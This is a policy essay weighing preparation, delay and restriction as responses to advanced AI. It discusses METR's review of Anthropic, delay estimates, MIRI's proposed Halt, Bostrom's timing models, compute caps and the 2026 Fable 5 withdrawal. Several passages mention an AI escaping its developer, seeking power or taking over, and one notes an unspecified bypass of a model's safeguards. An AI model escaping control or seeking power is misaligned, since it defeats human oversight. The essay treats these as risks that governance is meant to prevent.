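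They might also have to act on evidence they can't show the public. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable, and it is a good reason to send such evidence to a secure government office. But voters and legislators who can't see the evidence may not support an expensive response.

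Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only when something specific happens, which would save time. Someone still has to judge whether it has happened, and METR's use of the word "plausible" shows how unclear that can be. Whoever made the rule can also change it. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's latest safety policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Winter and Bullock also want governments to have flexibility, but a government that can easily update a rule can just as easily weaken it when acting on it becomes expensive.

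Governments could abuse their new capacity too. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. They would have legislators oversee the agencies, and would forbid officials to use AI systems that obey illegal orders. They also argue that a government can't easily use skill at testing models to oppress anyone.

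That is true of testing by itself. But a government that can only test models may be unable to stop a dangerous one, and the power to stop one quickly can also be used to threaten its developer. By leaving out emergency powers, Winter and Bullock make abuse less likely and a late response more likely. They acknowledge that this problem has no solution, only better and worse approaches.

The plan does not slow AI down. Governments would spend several years hiring and setting up laboratories while developers released new models every few months, so officials might know more each year and still fall further behind. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may one day be insufficient, and they would then expect substantial regulation. Their plan works if clear evidence of danger arrives early enough for governments to act on it. Such early evidence is likely if AI's effects spread gradually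 through products people can see, but unlikely if a small group discovers a method that needs only ten chips.

A government could improve its chances with little effort by deciding beforehand which finding would lead to which action, who would have to act, and how soon. For example, it could require a developer to treat a warning threshold as crossed whenever an independent evaluator finds this plausible, until someone shows otherwise. METR's November review would then have had immediate consequences. But such a rule would be more than preparation, because it would sometimes hold back a useful model on evidence that later turned out to be wrong.

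## Delaying advanced AI at the cost of its benefits

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its aims and behaviour match what people intend. Amodei wrote that no accident or security breach had prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he will extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory.

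*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes several other measures in the essay. Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It is moving more than 100 technical employees from making models more capable to safety and security work. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for capabilities research. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, "but far from all", of the lost time.

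Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. Its shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors don't seem to have expected a heavy loss. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company had finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the next stage. Another replied that somebody would probably expose such a public deception.

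### How much time a delay gains

The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The project used its own model of how AI speeds up AI research to compare when a capability would arrive with and without the postponement, and the results varied widely. The estimated delay is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime, so the later training run starts from a better position. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

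The 14-day wait would matter more if Anthropic applied it to every new model, because AI could then contribute less to building its successors. Amodei suggests that the law require 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that would limit the share of a company's computing that goes into capabilities research.

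| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Pretraining postponed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months to the same two milestones (Lifland); 126 days to superintelligence for a 60-day wait (Gould and Bostock) |
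| No more than 15 per cent of computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

The total delay is less than the sum of the waits for each model, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days would come to 84 days, but Gould and Bostock put the total delay at less than half of that. Häggström finds the offer hopelessly inadequate anyway, and compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

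These estimates all come from one group or its model, so they are less independent than they look. If AI helps researchers less than the model assumes, waiting before using it would gain less time, and postponing a large training run might gain more.

The limit on computing is unusual because people would wait longer for better AI but could use more of what already exists. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 to 19 per cent of its computing and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

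### A halt lasting decades

Amodei considers stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants to keep authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes that developers can build it safely. Lifland disagrees most with the claim about safety. He doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that his colleagues called in July for delaying superintelligence until 2040.

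The most detailed case for being able to stop AI development comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) propose an "Off Switch", the technical equipment, laws and institutions that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work everywhere. They want governments to eventually use it for a *Halt*, a worldwide moratorium that would last, possibly for decades, until researchers had good reason to think they could resume without catastrophe.

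Barnett and Scher divide a Halt into stages. Governments might first have to deal with an emergency, such as an AI that has escaped its developer. A pause of months or years would follow while governments built the means to enforce a longer moratorium. A Halt would have to cover the use of dangerous AI as well as its training. Barnett and Scher admit that it would be difficult to carry out, would slow AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy, because people would still have to decide how to resume.

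Barnett and Scher know that too few people agree with them for a Halt to happen now, so their main request is to preserve the option. Winter and Bullock take a similar position, but Barnett and Scher expect governments to need the option. They also ask when governments should use it. Halting on a false alarm would needlessly sacrifice large benefits, and halting too late might be useless. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention and the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer as precedents, but concede that neither required countries to give up anything as useful as AI.

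Some people inside the companies want similar tools. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies did not ask for a halt, but asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

### Counting the people alive today

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, people would die during any delay whom AI could have saved, which raises the question of how much a delay would have to improve safety to be justified.

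About 60 million people die each year, which is roughly 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI would either end almost all deaths soon after it arrived or kill everybody. Let r₀ be the risk that it kills everybody if developers go ahead now, and r₁ the risk if they wait a year. If the only aim is to maximise the chance that a person alive today survives, waiting is better when

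0.9925 × (1 − r₁) > 1 − r₀

When the risk of catastrophe is small, a year's delay must reduce it by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile. When the risk is 20 per cent, a reduction of 0.6 points is enough, because the people who die during the delay might have died in the catastrophe anyway.

How long to wait depends on how quickly waiting makes AI safer. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best choice is to wait ten years. By then the risk is 7 per cent, and about 7 per cent of the original population has died, but a person's overall chance of surviving has risen from 80 to 86 per cent. If research removes only a fiftieth each year, waiting even one year is a mistake.

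About 14 per cent of the people alive at the start of a 20-year Halt would die before it ended, and in practice more, because they would be getting older. On these premises, someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent should reject the Halt even if it would eliminate the risk. Someone who puts it at 20 per cent should accept the Halt only if it brings the risk below 7 per cent. Barnett and Scher consider extinction the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, so they can accept a much longer delay even without giving any weight to future generations.

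Anthropic's postponement easily passes this test. The estimated delay of two to three days makes it look ineffective, but also limits the lives lost to about 0.005 per cent of the population. The postponement is therefore worthwhile if six weeks of extra work on security and alignment lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in 20,000.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) develops this way of thinking much further. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is safe. In his simplest model, if people could expect 40 more years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 after a launch without catastrophe, launching would raise their life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below about 97 per cent.

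That result compares launching with never launching, so it is little help in deciding whether to wait five years. Bostrom's fuller models allow for progress in safety, better lives after superintelligence, and the possibility that people value extra years less when they already have many. Accepting high risks is still often the best choice in these models, and giving more weight to the worst off favours going faster. For many parameter settings, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

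Bostrom offers this as only a partial answer. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* explains that he had also planned to analyse what timing would minimise existential risk, but left this out for length. When a critic complained that the calculation assumed away nearly every moral and practical problem, Bostrom replied that concern for existing people might be one part of a more plausible view. Existing people also care about things other than their own survival. A parent, for example, might refuse a gamble that raised the family's average life expectancy but would probably kill the children.

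### Counting future generations

Bostrom (2003) reaches a very different result in *Astronomical Waste*. He concludes that people who want to maximise total happiness should maximise the chance that an advanced civilisation eventually spreads through the reachable universe, with speed a minor concern. Every year of delay loses some of the happy lives that such a civilisation could support, but galaxies last for billions of years, so this loss is small compared with a catastrophe that could prevent all of those lives.

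Suppose that the future could last a billion years, each equally valuable. A year of delay loses a billionth of that value, while reducing the risk of losing that future by one percentage point saves a hundredth of it in expectation. The reduction therefore justifies a delay of up to 10 million years, or more if the future is longer. If only people alive today count, the same reduction justifies a delay of up to about 16 months.

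This gap depends mainly on who counts. The longer figure rests on the assumptions that creating a happy future person is a benefit comparable to saving someone already alive, and that distant centuries matter as much as this one. Many people reject one or both. The gap also depends on the premise that AI would end most deaths. If AI prevented only a tenth of them, a year of delay would lead to the deaths of 0.075 per cent of people now alive, and the gap would shrink by a factor of ten, because the longer figure hardly depends on whether AI cures anything.

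The case for delay also depends on the type of catastrophe. If AI killed half of humanity and the survivors recovered, people alive today would suffer half the loss they would suffer from extinction, but almost none of a billion-year future would be lost. *Astronomical Waste* therefore supports delay to prevent such a disaster far less strongly than it supports delay to prevent extinction.

Both calculations also assume that the delay ends, but wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that it might not. AI has advanced quickly because investors keep spending more, and if a pause interrupted that spending, it might not resume for a long time. On either calculation, a pause with a 1 per cent chance of becoming permanent would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe by roughly one extra percentage point to be worthwhile. Counting future generations doesn't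 remove this problem, because a civilisation that never develops the technology also loses most of its potential future. Still, a temporary fall in investment is far more likely than a permanent end to AI research.

The people who make the decision may weigh the risk differently from the public. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Safety research might then reduce the total risk less than expected, since these actors could respond to each improvement by launching sooner.

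### How the form of AI changes the answer

All these calculations depend on how much a year of delay would reduce the risk, which depends on the form AI takes. Delaying large training runs would do almost nothing about a method that needs only ten chips. It also wouldn't stop customers from letting existing models reason for longer or connecting agents to one another. It would postpone the benefits of the next large language model while leaving the danger from other forms nearly unchanged.

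A recent proposal from OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has a similar weakness. Developers would agree not to cross limits based on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, until they can understand and monitor AI better. Pachocki acknowledges that the limits would miss advances made outside pretraining. They could also miss an AI that had learned from video or its own experience, since it might not predict text. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that the limits would help, but less than other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could manipulate the measure.

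Waiting before using a new model for research depends less on what form advanced AI takes, since a company could apply the wait to anything it trains. But the wait slows only the research that AI does, so it makes no difference if a person has the crucial idea.

Stockpiled computing could make a new method more dangerous when it arrives. If developers kept their largest training runs at today's size for three years, while chip prices and spending followed the trends that Genewein and colleagues report, they could then afford runs about 50 times as large. Anyone who found a better method at that point could use all that computing at once to train an inefficient first version or run huge numbers of copies. If training runs had grown steadily instead, people would have seen smaller versions along the way.

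*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes letting training continue and delaying only the use of each new model inside the company, because developers who stopped training would accumulate improved algorithms and apply them all together later.

The warning about chip stockpiles conflicts with the warning that investors would leave, because companies would buy fewer chips if a pause caused an AI winter. Opponents of delay can make either argument, but they shouldn't give both full weight. A Halt that limited chip production as well as training would prevent most of the stockpile, though it would also leave fewer chips for useful services.

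Delay may be more valuable if AI takes an unfamiliar form, because people will need time to recognise it and recalibrate their tests. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report came out more than three months after the date the report covered, even though the models were of a familiar kind. By that standard, a 14-day wait is far too short for outsiders to study a new paradigm, and even 90 days would barely be enough. annawang would start with a ten-day wait and perhaps extend it to 90 days, because some problems, such as those involving swarms of agents or long-term memory, take longer to appear.

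A delay is most useful after an early version exists but before anyone depends on it, which is also when Bostrom would pause. An earlier delay would give researchers no system to examine, though governments could still use the time to repair software and prepare for epidemics. Planners can't count on being able to pause at the best moment, however, because a patchwork of agents might never have a launch date, and a small group might not tell anyone that it had built an early version.

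### Rivals who carry on

A company that slows down may let a less careful one get ahead. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post illustrated this with a careful company that has an 80 per cent chance of developing AI successfully, while its rivals have a 60 per cent chance. If a six-week delay makes it 5 percentage points more likely that a rival will get there first, the overall risk rises by one percentage point, because the rival's risk is 20 points higher. The deaths that AI could have prevented in those six weeks amount to less than 0.1 per cent of the population. For a short delay by one company, competition is therefore a much stronger objection than lost benefits.

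The strength of this objection depends on how much ground the company loses. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the AI Futures Project is right that the postponement sets the company back only a few days, it should hardly change who is ahead. The objection also assumes that the company slowing down is safer than its rivals, which every company has reason to believe about itself.

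A rule for all American companies would address competition among them, but not competition from China. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to imitate and less to steal. This is plausible while Chinese companies are building the same kind of AI. It would no longer hold if a Chinese laboratory found a different method, and the American lead in language models might then matter very little.

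Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. But the lead would cover only a short delay. The cap on research computing might use up all of it if Chinese companies didn't slow down as well, and the lead would be too short for a delay until 2040 or a Halt of several decades.

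Barnett and Scher think an American halt would be unstable for this reason but could still be a useful beginning. The United States could use the time its lead gives it to negotiate, and stopping its own companies would show that it took the danger seriously. Lifland would likewise pause research as soon as possible and try hard for an agreement with China. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

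An agreement would also require each side to check that the other had stopped. Barnett and Scher would mainly monitor chips, because large numbers of them are easy to detect and few companies make them. They warn that better algorithms may reduce the number needed for a dangerous AI, and that countries may learn to make their own chips. A Halt would therefore become harder to verify the longer it lasted, and a government that suspected its rival had found a method that needs less compute would have little reason to keep waiting.

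## Restricting who may build AI at the cost of liberty

Instead of delaying AI for everyone, governments could let a few approved developers build powerful AI and forbid everyone else from doing so. This might take little time, but it would restrict people's freedom. How much freedom they would lose depends on how easy dangerous AI is to build. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) examines the hardest case, a weapon of mass destruction that almost anyone could make at home.

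### An urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies that do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls but no black one so far, which he attributes to luck.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which a nuclear bomb needs only a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the hypothetical, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them the secret. The government could close every physics department, but some of the expelled students would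 work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass, but pieces would remain everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people would accept informers, police raids and constant monitoring after a few cities had been destroyed.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population or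 the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives would help only a little, and that secrecy and deterrence would eventually fail. Far more effective preventive policing would be enough to protect against some dangers, and far stronger global governance would be enough for others, but a general defence would require both. He describes a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings in real time, and officials send police or a drone if something looks suspicious. The system would cost $140 per person each year, which is less than 1 per cent of world output.

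Such a system would take many years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly unused.

### Tyranny, abuse and error

Bostrom argues only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He offers one reason in favour of surveillance, without recommending the tags, and says that people should weigh it against other considerations, most of which he leaves out because they are well known. Surveillance could help despots survive rebellions, let a majority impose its beliefs, and make everyone more timid. A world government that fell under a bad ideology might never lose power, because no other state would be left to show that people could live differently.

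Leaving the system unused does not remove these dangers. Bostrom calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism" and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warned that cameras in every home might operate lawfully for years and still give a later government too powerful a tool for abuse. Bostrom answers that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. Designers could also require several independent bodies to agree before anyone saw a recording. He leaves open how likely such safeguards are to work.

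In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted the premise that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warned against relying too much on governance. If he is right about the trend, people would give up their privacy for very little. Other critics ask why a society with such powers would wait for a dangerous technology to appear when it could control the research that leads to it. The easy-nukes story is a partial answer to them, since the ban on physics in that story also fails.

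Even honest officials would make many mistakes. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass murder whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the monitoring system identified 99 per cent of them and wrongly accused only 0.1 per cent of everybody else, it would accuse about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter, and still miss 80 plotters. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of several cities, the public would probably accept the jailing of 100 innocent people for each plotter. To achieve even that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse no more than about one person in 10,000.

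### How many people could build it

AI differs from easy nukes because a builder doesn't have to be malicious. Someone who sincerely believes a system is safe could release one that seeks power, so a government would have to worry about everyone able to build it. If n groups can build a dangerous AI, and each independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does is

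1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If five companies each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 5 per cent, but if 10,000 groups each have that chance, a catastrophe is practically certain. For 10,000 groups to have a total risk of 5 per cent, each group's chance would have to be about one in 200,000. Real groups aren't independent, since they copy one another's methods and precautions, but this weakens the result without overturning it.

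A government can send inspectors to five companies, but not to the tens of thousands of groups that Byrnes thinks could build a brain-like AI once the method was known. It would have to find out what people were running on their own computers, and encryption would hide much of that. Bostrom points out that cameras could get around encryption by recording what people type and what appears on their screens. If the AI could run on ordinary computers, matching the protection that company inspections provide could therefore require the government to watch people write letters and do research at home.

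Open-weight models fall between these extremes. Training one may take a giant data centre, but anyone with enough chips can run it after its release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints. A government that wants to keep such a model from the public has to act before its release.

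### Limits on computing while chips are scarce

Restriction can be much less intrusive if dangerous AI still needs enormous amounts of computing. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre relies on this condition when he proposes that governments prevent superintelligence with two hard caps. No AI output could draw on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no model could run at more than 10^20 FLOP a second. About 100,000 H100s at full capacity would run at the second cap and reach the first in about four months. Developers would have to report their computing once it reached 10^25 FLOP in total or 10^18 FLOP a second. Because the caps count the computing used to run a model as well as to train it, they would cover long reasoning, which current laws leave out.

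Much of the enforcement would be built into the chips. One company makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and one manufacturer produces most of the chips, so governments could require security features during manufacturing. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list and to stop working when its licence ran out. Its response time could also show roughly where it was, because no signal travels faster than light. A chip that answers a message within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometres from the sender. Aguirre argues that only a handful of companies would have new duties and that nobody would need to look at their data.

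For AGI short of superintelligence, he relies more on liability and licences. Anyone who built a system that combined high autonomy, generality and intelligence would be liable for the harm it did, even without negligence, and executives might face criminal charges. Developers could avoid the strictest rules by leaving out one of the three properties. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but not general. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he argues that people could get almost everything they want from such "Tool AI". He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he considers a real drawback.

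Aguirre also concedes that the caps would become harder to maintain. As chips improve, the rules would apply to smaller clusters and eventually perhaps to single processors, and better algorithms might require lower caps. He cites a finding that the computing needed for a given performance in image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take about 10^23 in ten years. After 13 years, one gaming chip could do the computation in a year, if it had enough memory. Regulators who began with a few data centres would then have to extend the rules to home computers or let the ability spread.

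Byrnes's ten-chip system would fall outside the restrictions from the start, because it would run at a hundredth of the speed that triggers reporting. A patchwork of agents might fall outside them too. Chips that train a large model together need very fast connections, which an approved list can block, but agents that send each other text need only the internet.

The caps would therefore provide extra time, which is all Aguirre claims they would do in the long run. They would also restrict more now than when he proposed them. In March 2025, no training run had used 10^27 FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 that year, and if they kept growing about fourfold a year, they would reach the 10^27 cap in 2026 or 2027.

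### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, draw the opposite conclusion from the same fall in costs. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call policies like Aguirre's "nonproliferation" and argue that criminals will ignore licences and that monitoring data centres will become less practical as training gets cheaper. Governments would then need increasingly harsh measures to keep the restrictions working.

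They also think restriction creates its own dangers. If only a few companies may build advanced models, thousands of products will depend on each model, and one flaw will affect them all. They compare this to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many people used Windows. A policy that relies on keeping a model secret can fail in a day if somebody leaks the weights. If only a few companies have the expertise to build such models, outsiders lose the close access they need for safety research.

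Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient, so that it can withstand misuse no matter who built the AI. Someone who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot still needs materials and equipment, and governments can restrict those. Bostrom suggests a similar partial measure, in which a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that customers didn't need their own machines. This would inconvenience some biologists without affecting anyone else.

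Resilience works best against harms that are limited and repeated, because people can recover and learn from them. No defence works against easy nukes, and Byrnes doubts that better security would stop a superintelligence. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI could do something from which society can't recover. If it could, and only a few companies could build it, Aguirre's caps look like a moderate sacrifice of liberty. If anyone could build it, neither approach looks adequate, because resilience might fail and effective restriction would require something close to the tags. That possibility makes the years in which chips are still scarce more valuable, but it leaves open what governments should do when those years end.

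### Two models withdrawn in one evening

The United States tried a much narrower restriction in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with safeguards for public use. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

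Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company said the demonstration it had seen exposed only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and outsiders could not check its account because the government published neither the order nor its reasons.

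In late June, the government let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had first agreed to security commitments.

The episode shows that a government can restrict a model within hours, without a new law. It could act that fast because it knew whom to write to, and because Anthropic controlled access to its models and obeyed. If Anthropic had already published the weights, withdrawing its service would not have stopped people from using the copies. If a small group had built the system and told nobody, the government would not have known to send it an order. In a patchwork, agents that lost one model could switch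 to another. The order restricted who could use the models but did not forbid Anthropic to train more capable ones.

The government acted quickly but with little accountability. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the directive's most likely legal basis is a 2018 export control law. That law lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used this power to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, but never so broadly. Just Security also found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Department of War.

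### Licensing without a licensing law

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump had signed an executive order that called for a voluntary system of government review before release and expressly did not authorise mandatory licensing. After the withdrawal, companies had reason to doubt that they could refuse. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had asked it to. In July the administration approved a wider launch.

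Adam Conner, a technology policy specialist, argues in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the system is voluntary in name only, because the action against Anthropic serves as a threat to everyone else. One withdrawal and one delayed launch are little evidence of a system, but a threat can work without the government repeating it, and developers may now ask for approval that no law requires.

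The government finished the framework in August without publishing it. In October, Conner (2026) again called the result de facto licensing, in an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare titled *The Many Open Questions*. Conner said the public still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. According to the AI Now Institute, only the participating companies would see the details.

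Secrecy makes abuse hard to detect. Conner imagines an administration that gives its own party early access to a powerful model before an election, or that blocks one company's release and approves a competitor's. There is no evidence that either has happened, but under the present arrangement either could happen without leaving any.

Several critics accept that the government should have the power to restrict AI models but object to how it used that power. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result arbitrary and raises the suspicion that the government wanted to punish Anthropic, but agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. Tech Policy Press also considers review before release reasonable in principle. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, a right to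 go to court and perhaps a congressional veto. Such a law need not slow the first response, since a court could review an order after it took effect, and it would make a mistaken or malicious order easier to reverse.

### The values at stake

Restriction affects liberties in different ways, and its effect on privacy depends most on the form AI takes. Capping a few data centres would hardly reduce privacy, but controlling home computers could destroy it. Even the June order might have reduced privacy if Anthropic had tried to keep serving Americans, because the company would have had to check its customers' citizenship.

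Free inquiry is most at risk when the danger lies in an idea. Researchers can still publish and experiment with small models if dangerous AI needs a giant data centre. But if it needs only an algorithm, an effective restriction has to stop people from publishing that algorithm, and American courts rarely let the government block a publication in advance. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is uncertain whether model weights count as speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

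Restriction can also weaken competition, since large companies can afford licences and lawyers more easily than small ones. War on the Rocks warns that sudden withdrawals push customers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. If that happened, an American restriction would reduce American influence over AI but not AI use by much. To counter concentration at home, Aguirre proposes supporting public and nonprofit developers and spreading ownership of the large companies, though those measures would need their own political support.

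Restrictions could strengthen or weaken **democratic control**. Without them, a few executives decide what to release. Public limits set by a legislature would give voters more say, but a secret framework mostly transfers the decision to officials. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* presents the June order as part of a quiet shift of such questions out of open politics. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes a wider pattern in which broad executive discretion bypasses ordinary rulemaking.

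Safety is an argument for restricting who may build AI, since having fewer developers means fewer chances of a fatal mistake. But restriction can also make people less safe. Withdrawing a model takes it away from people who use it to find and fix security flaws, and a government that controls the only powerful AI could use it to stay in office. Whether restriction makes people safer on balance depends on who holds the power to restrict and how many others could build the technology.

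Some designs protect safety without giving up much liberty. Aguirre suggests that chips might accept a licence only if several issuers had signed it. If any three of five governments had to sign, no single government could approve a dangerous training run, and a hostile one could not shut down a company by refusing to sign. However, any three governments could still stop everyone by refusing together, and the rule would not affect older chips built without the licence lock.

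## Choosing between precautions when the form is unknown

Low-cost preparation would probably fail against a small, unknown group. Lives are lost if AI is delayed, and restriction reduces people's liberty, though either sacrifice might turn out to be unnecessary. Governments have to choose among these strategies before they know what form advanced AI will take, and experts disagree about how likely each form is. Greenblatt, for instance, sees about a 3 per cent chance that a small team will jump to superintelligence within two weeks, while Byrnes expects something very similar to happen.

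### Testing plans against many futures

Robert Lempert, a researcher at RAND, uses the term *deep uncertainty* for situations like this, in which people don't know, or can't agree on, how likely different futures are or how actions lead to results.

In 1982, as a British fleet sailed to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged colleagues to predict the course of the war with their computer models of combat. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight rather than predictions. *Robust Decision Making* grew out of arguments like this one. Its premise is that a model too unreliable to predict a war may still help a commander decide which forces to bring.

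Analysts who use the method start with a few possible strategies instead of a forecast. They use a computer model to test each strategy in hundreds or thousands of plausible futures and look for what its failures have in common. Then they revise the strategy and test it again. Lempert (2025) explains in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the aim is to make better decisions without better predictions. A *robust* strategy does acceptably well in many futures, though it may not be the best in any of them.

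Lempert and a colleague used the method to compare four climate policies: doing nothing, taxing carbon, subsidising clean technology, and combining the tax with the subsidy. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they selected 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible. Every future reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten. The combined policy came close to the best available result across a wide range of futures.

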